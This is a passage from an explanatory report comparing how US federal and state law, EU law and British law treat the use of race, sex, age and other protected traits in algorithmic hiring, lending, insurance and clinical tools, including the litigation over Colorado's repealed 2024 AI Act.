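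Even if the plaintiffs win, a race-based program could still face a challenge under the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which gives everyone the same right to make contracts regardless of race. In 2024 a federal appeals court relied on that law to block the Fearless Fund, a venture capital firm, from running a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women. A lender could answer that ECOA specifically authorizes its program, an argument the Fearless Fund didn't have.

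### Colorado's exclusion for diversity

Colorado came closer than any other state to writing an exception for helpful uses of traits into a law on AI. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. The definition covered both unlawful differential treatment and unlawful impact, but it had two relevant exclusions. As the text in Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Enrolled* (2024) shows, a company could use a system for the sole purpose of:

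- testing itself to identify, mitigate or prevent discrimination
- "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination"

The scope of the second exclusion is unclear. On a narrow reading, it covered outreach, such as using a model to decide where to advertise a job so that more Black candidates apply. Such outreach resembles the national advertisement in *Duffy v. Wolle*. On a broader reading, it also covered a college that used a model to admit more Black students, since admitted students are "participants" in its programs. On either reading, the exclusion would have protected a company only from claims under Colorado's AI Act, and an employer could still have faced a claim under Title VII.

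xAI, the company that develops the Grok language model, challenged the Act in federal court on April 9, 2026. One of its claims was that the exclusion wrote discrimination into law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The United States joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* described this as the Trump administration's first litigation to limit the states' power to regulate AI.

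The federal government made two equal protection arguments. It first argued that Colorado compelled discrimination, because companies would have to monitor their models' results and adjust them to remove disparities, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". Its second argument, which PPC Land reports under the label "authorized discrimination", challenged the exclusion for diversity. The Justice Department (2026) called this exclusion a carveout for "discriminatory algorithms". That description assumes the broad reading, because a system that only finds more applicants doesn't reject anyone.

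No court has decided either argument. On April 27 a magistrate judge barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the Act, or any replacement for it, until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. Colorado then repealed the Act before it took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14.

Starting on January 1, 2027, Colorado's new law will require companies to tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) explains that people who get an adverse result can correct wrong data and ask a human to review the decision. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), legislators removed the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the requirement to assess a system's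 impact. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) no longer defines algorithmic discrimination, so it has no definition from which helpful uses could be excluded.

EPIC, a privacy group, thinks some or all of xAI's claims may now be moot. The case is still open, and xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts rules for the new law to ask for an injunction. The docket showed no such request in mid-November. The company could object to other parts of the new law, but it would have trouble getting a ruling on an exclusion that never took effect and no longer exists.

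### State laws on unequal effects

Other states apply their existing discrimination laws to automated decisions. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating on the basis of a protected trait. In December 2025, New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted disparate impact rules that cover employment, housing and credit and explain how the doctrine applies to automated tools.

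Illinois also prohibits employers from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected trait. The ban obviously applies to the employer that trained a model on address alone, but it has no exception for good motives. An employer that gave extra points to applicants from the south of the city to hire more people from group B would also be using address as a proxy.

California's employment rules, in effect since October 1, 2025, give employers a reason to measure disparities. In a discrimination case, a court may consider whether the employer tested its system for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on Title VII, records of that testing could be evidence against the employer, so an employer that replaces a model would be wise to record what was wrong with the old one as well as how the racial gap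 changed.

New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor calculate selection or scoring rates by sex, by race and by the two combined, and to publish the results. The combined categories can reveal disadvantages like the one An and colleagues found for Black men. But an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 can keep using the tool without violating the city's audit law, and its applicants would have to sue under another law.

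States can also act on lending. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The settlement doesn't establish that the practice was unlawful, but it shows why lenders can't ignore unequal effects even though the CFPB has dropped its test.

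If a court accepted the federal government's first argument in Colorado, it would threaten most of these laws, because they also give companies a reason to look at results by race.

### Race in clinical tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, and a 2024 regulation under it specifically addresses patient care decision tools. Hospitals and other providers must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age or another protected trait as an input, and then to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. Providers had to comply from May 1, 2025. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, but it did not remove the duty to check tools that use race.

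Kidney medicine shows why regulators were concerned. A widely used formula estimated kidney function from a blood test, then multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Patients can generally start accumulating time on the transplant waiting list when the estimate falls to 20 or below. For a Black patient whose estimate without the adjustment was 18, the formula gave:

$$18 \times 1.159 \approx 20.9$$

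The adjustment made this patient's kidneys appear too healthy to qualify for the transplant waiting list. Its designers had tried to make the formula more accurate for Black patients, but the adjustment delayed their access to transplants.

In 2021, specialists introduced a formula for estimating kidney function that does not use race. In January 2023, the national transplant network began requiring hospitals to credit Black candidates with the waiting time they had lost under the old formula. This remedy depends on each patient's race, but only to undo the earlier use of race. Because there are too few kidneys for everyone, it also moves those patients ahead of others.

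The 2024 regulation doesn't ban race as an input. A clinic could still use a diabetes model that includes race if it had checked that the model was more accurate and didn't lead to worse care for any group. But the duty to search covers only tools that use a protected trait. The algorithm that produced racial disparities by predicting patients' costs didn't use race, so this part of the rule wouldn't have required a hospital to look for it, though the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

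### Accuracy as a defense in Europe

European Union law also has two main categories. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favorably because of a protected trait. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. An organization can therefore justify indirect discrimination much as a U.S. employer can show business necessity. It can justify direct discrimination only under a few exceptions in the legislation, such as a genuine occupational requirement. These exceptions are broad mainly for age.

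A Finnish credit company's scoring system gave women more points than men and Swedish speakers more points than Finnish speakers. The company refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man who would have gotten it if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal held that this was direct discrimination and ordered the company to stop, under threat of a €100,000 fine. The system benefited women and a linguistic minority, and the company's statistics may have been correct, but neither point was a defense.

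A 2004 EU directive required insurers to charge men and women the same but let member states allow different prices where sex was a determining factor in the risk and reliable data supported the difference. In *Test-Achats* (2011), a case brought by a Belgian consumer group, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exception because it had no end date and so contradicted the directive's goal of equal treatment. From December 21, 2012, insurers could no longer charge men and women different prices under new contracts.

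*Test-Achats* reached the same result as *Manhart*, but it also shows that a ban on using sex to set prices can cost women money. Suppose women drivers average €400 a year in claims and men average €600. With equal numbers of each, a single price has to be about €500 to cover claims, so women pay €100 more than before. For annuities, the ban benefits women.

After the ruling, the European Commission issued guidelines that let insurers keep recording sex and use it to estimate their overall costs, as long as no individual pays a different price because of it. The Supreme Court left employers a similar option in *Manhart*. The Commission also allowed inputs that correlate with sex but affect risk in their own right, such as the size of a car's engine.

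In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 makes the same distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, and the ban on pricing insurance by sex survived Britain's departure from the EU. British law may be easier to use against an opaque model. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), minority candidates passed a civil service test at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the candidates could bring a claim without explaining the difference, though the employer could still try to justify the test.

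The Equality Act also has a one-way rule like the one for elderly borrowers in the United States. A person without a disability can't claim disability discrimination because an employer treated a disabled person more favorably. The Americans with Disabilities Act has a similar rule.

### Ties and positive action

Both EU and British law permit some positive action, meaning measures that help an underrepresented or disadvantaged group. Training and outreach are the easiest to defend. At the point of selection, the Court of Justice has allowed little more than a tiebreaker:

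- In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule in the German city of Bremen that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented.
- In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because a man could still win for reasons specific to him.
- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that let a university appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

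The Equality Act takes much the same approach. An employer may prefer someone from a disadvantaged or underrepresented group if that person is "as qualified as" the other candidate, but may not have a policy of always doing so.

Predictive models rarely produce exact ties, so an employer might be tempted to treat unequal candidates as equal. Cheshire Police, which did not use a model, treated the 127 candidates who had passed its recruitment process as equally good, then gave preference to those from underrepresented groups. In 2019 an employment tribunal did not believe that all 127 were equal, and so ruled that the force had discriminated against Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man.

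An employer with a well-tested model could argue more convincingly that two candidates are tied. If the model's scores are typically off by five points, they are not good evidence that a candidate who scored 81 is better than one who scored 80. But the employer would still have to consider what else it knows about the two. It would also repeat Cheshire's mistake if it treated everyone above 60 as tied.

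A tiebreaker would help the saleswomen little. The trait-aware model scores a woman above a low-rated man only because it considers sex, so the firm would need other evidence that the two were equally qualified before it could use the tiebreaker.

### Sensitive data for finding bias

European privacy law can make bias hard to detect. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes an exception. Developers of high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring and lending, may process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Several conditions apply:

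- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough.
- The developer limits access to the data and does not pass them to others.
- The developer records why it needed the data.
- It deletes them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends.

Because of the last condition, the exception suits testing and training but not a model that needs each applicant's ethnicity at prediction time. The exception also applies only to data protection law, so a developer that used the data to set a separate cutoff for each ethnic group would still commit direct discrimination. Sex and age are not special categories, so the sales firm wouldn't need the exception to compare men's and women's ratings.

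In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them, as part of a package that would also postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The proposal would make more audits possible without changing what counts as discrimination.

The United Kingdom's Data Protection Act 2018 allows an organization to process data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity. The organization can't rely on that permission to make decisions about a particular person.

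### Whether any of these is a category of disparate benefit

The table compares what each statute or regulation allows an organization to do with a protected trait. "Correcting" means using information about the trait to change a model, while still scoring everyone by the same rule.

| Rule | Measuring | Correcting | Deciding by the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA, age | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not against people aged 62 or over |
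| ECOA, race and sex, for-profit lenders | Limited outside mortgages | Doubtful if done to favor a group | No, since July 2026 |
| Colorado's 2024 Act (repealed before it took effect) | Yes | Yes | Unclear, for widening a pool |
| California employment rules | Encouraged | Evidence in the employer's favor | No general permission |
| Section 1557 rule on clinical tools | Required for tools that use the trait | Required where there is a risk of discrimination | Not banned outright |
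| EU law | Yes, under strict conditions for sensitive data | Yes | Mostly as a tiebreaker |
| British law | Yes | Yes, if it treats nobody less favorably because of a trait | Mostly as a tiebreaker, with more room for disability |

None of these rules permits the use of a protected trait just because a group would gain from better prediction. Special purpose credit programs depend on a group's lack of credit, and positive action depends on disadvantage or underrepresentation. A lender or employer could meet either condition even if its new model predicted no better than the one it replaced. The AI Act's exception concerns bias, so a developer couldn't rely on it merely because data on ethnicity would make an unbiased model more accurate.

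The landlord who replaces a deposit rule with a trait-blind model doesn't need any of these exceptions, but none of them gives tenants a right to demand that a landlord use such a model.

The age provision in ECOA comes closest to permitting only helpful uses of a protected trait. It lets lenders use age openly in a statistically sound model but forbids them to count it against elderly applicants. A legislature could copy this design for other traits, but age was easier for Congress because the Supreme Court requires only a rational basis for laws that classify people by age. A law that let lenders count race only in favor of Black borrowers would have to survive strict scrutiny.
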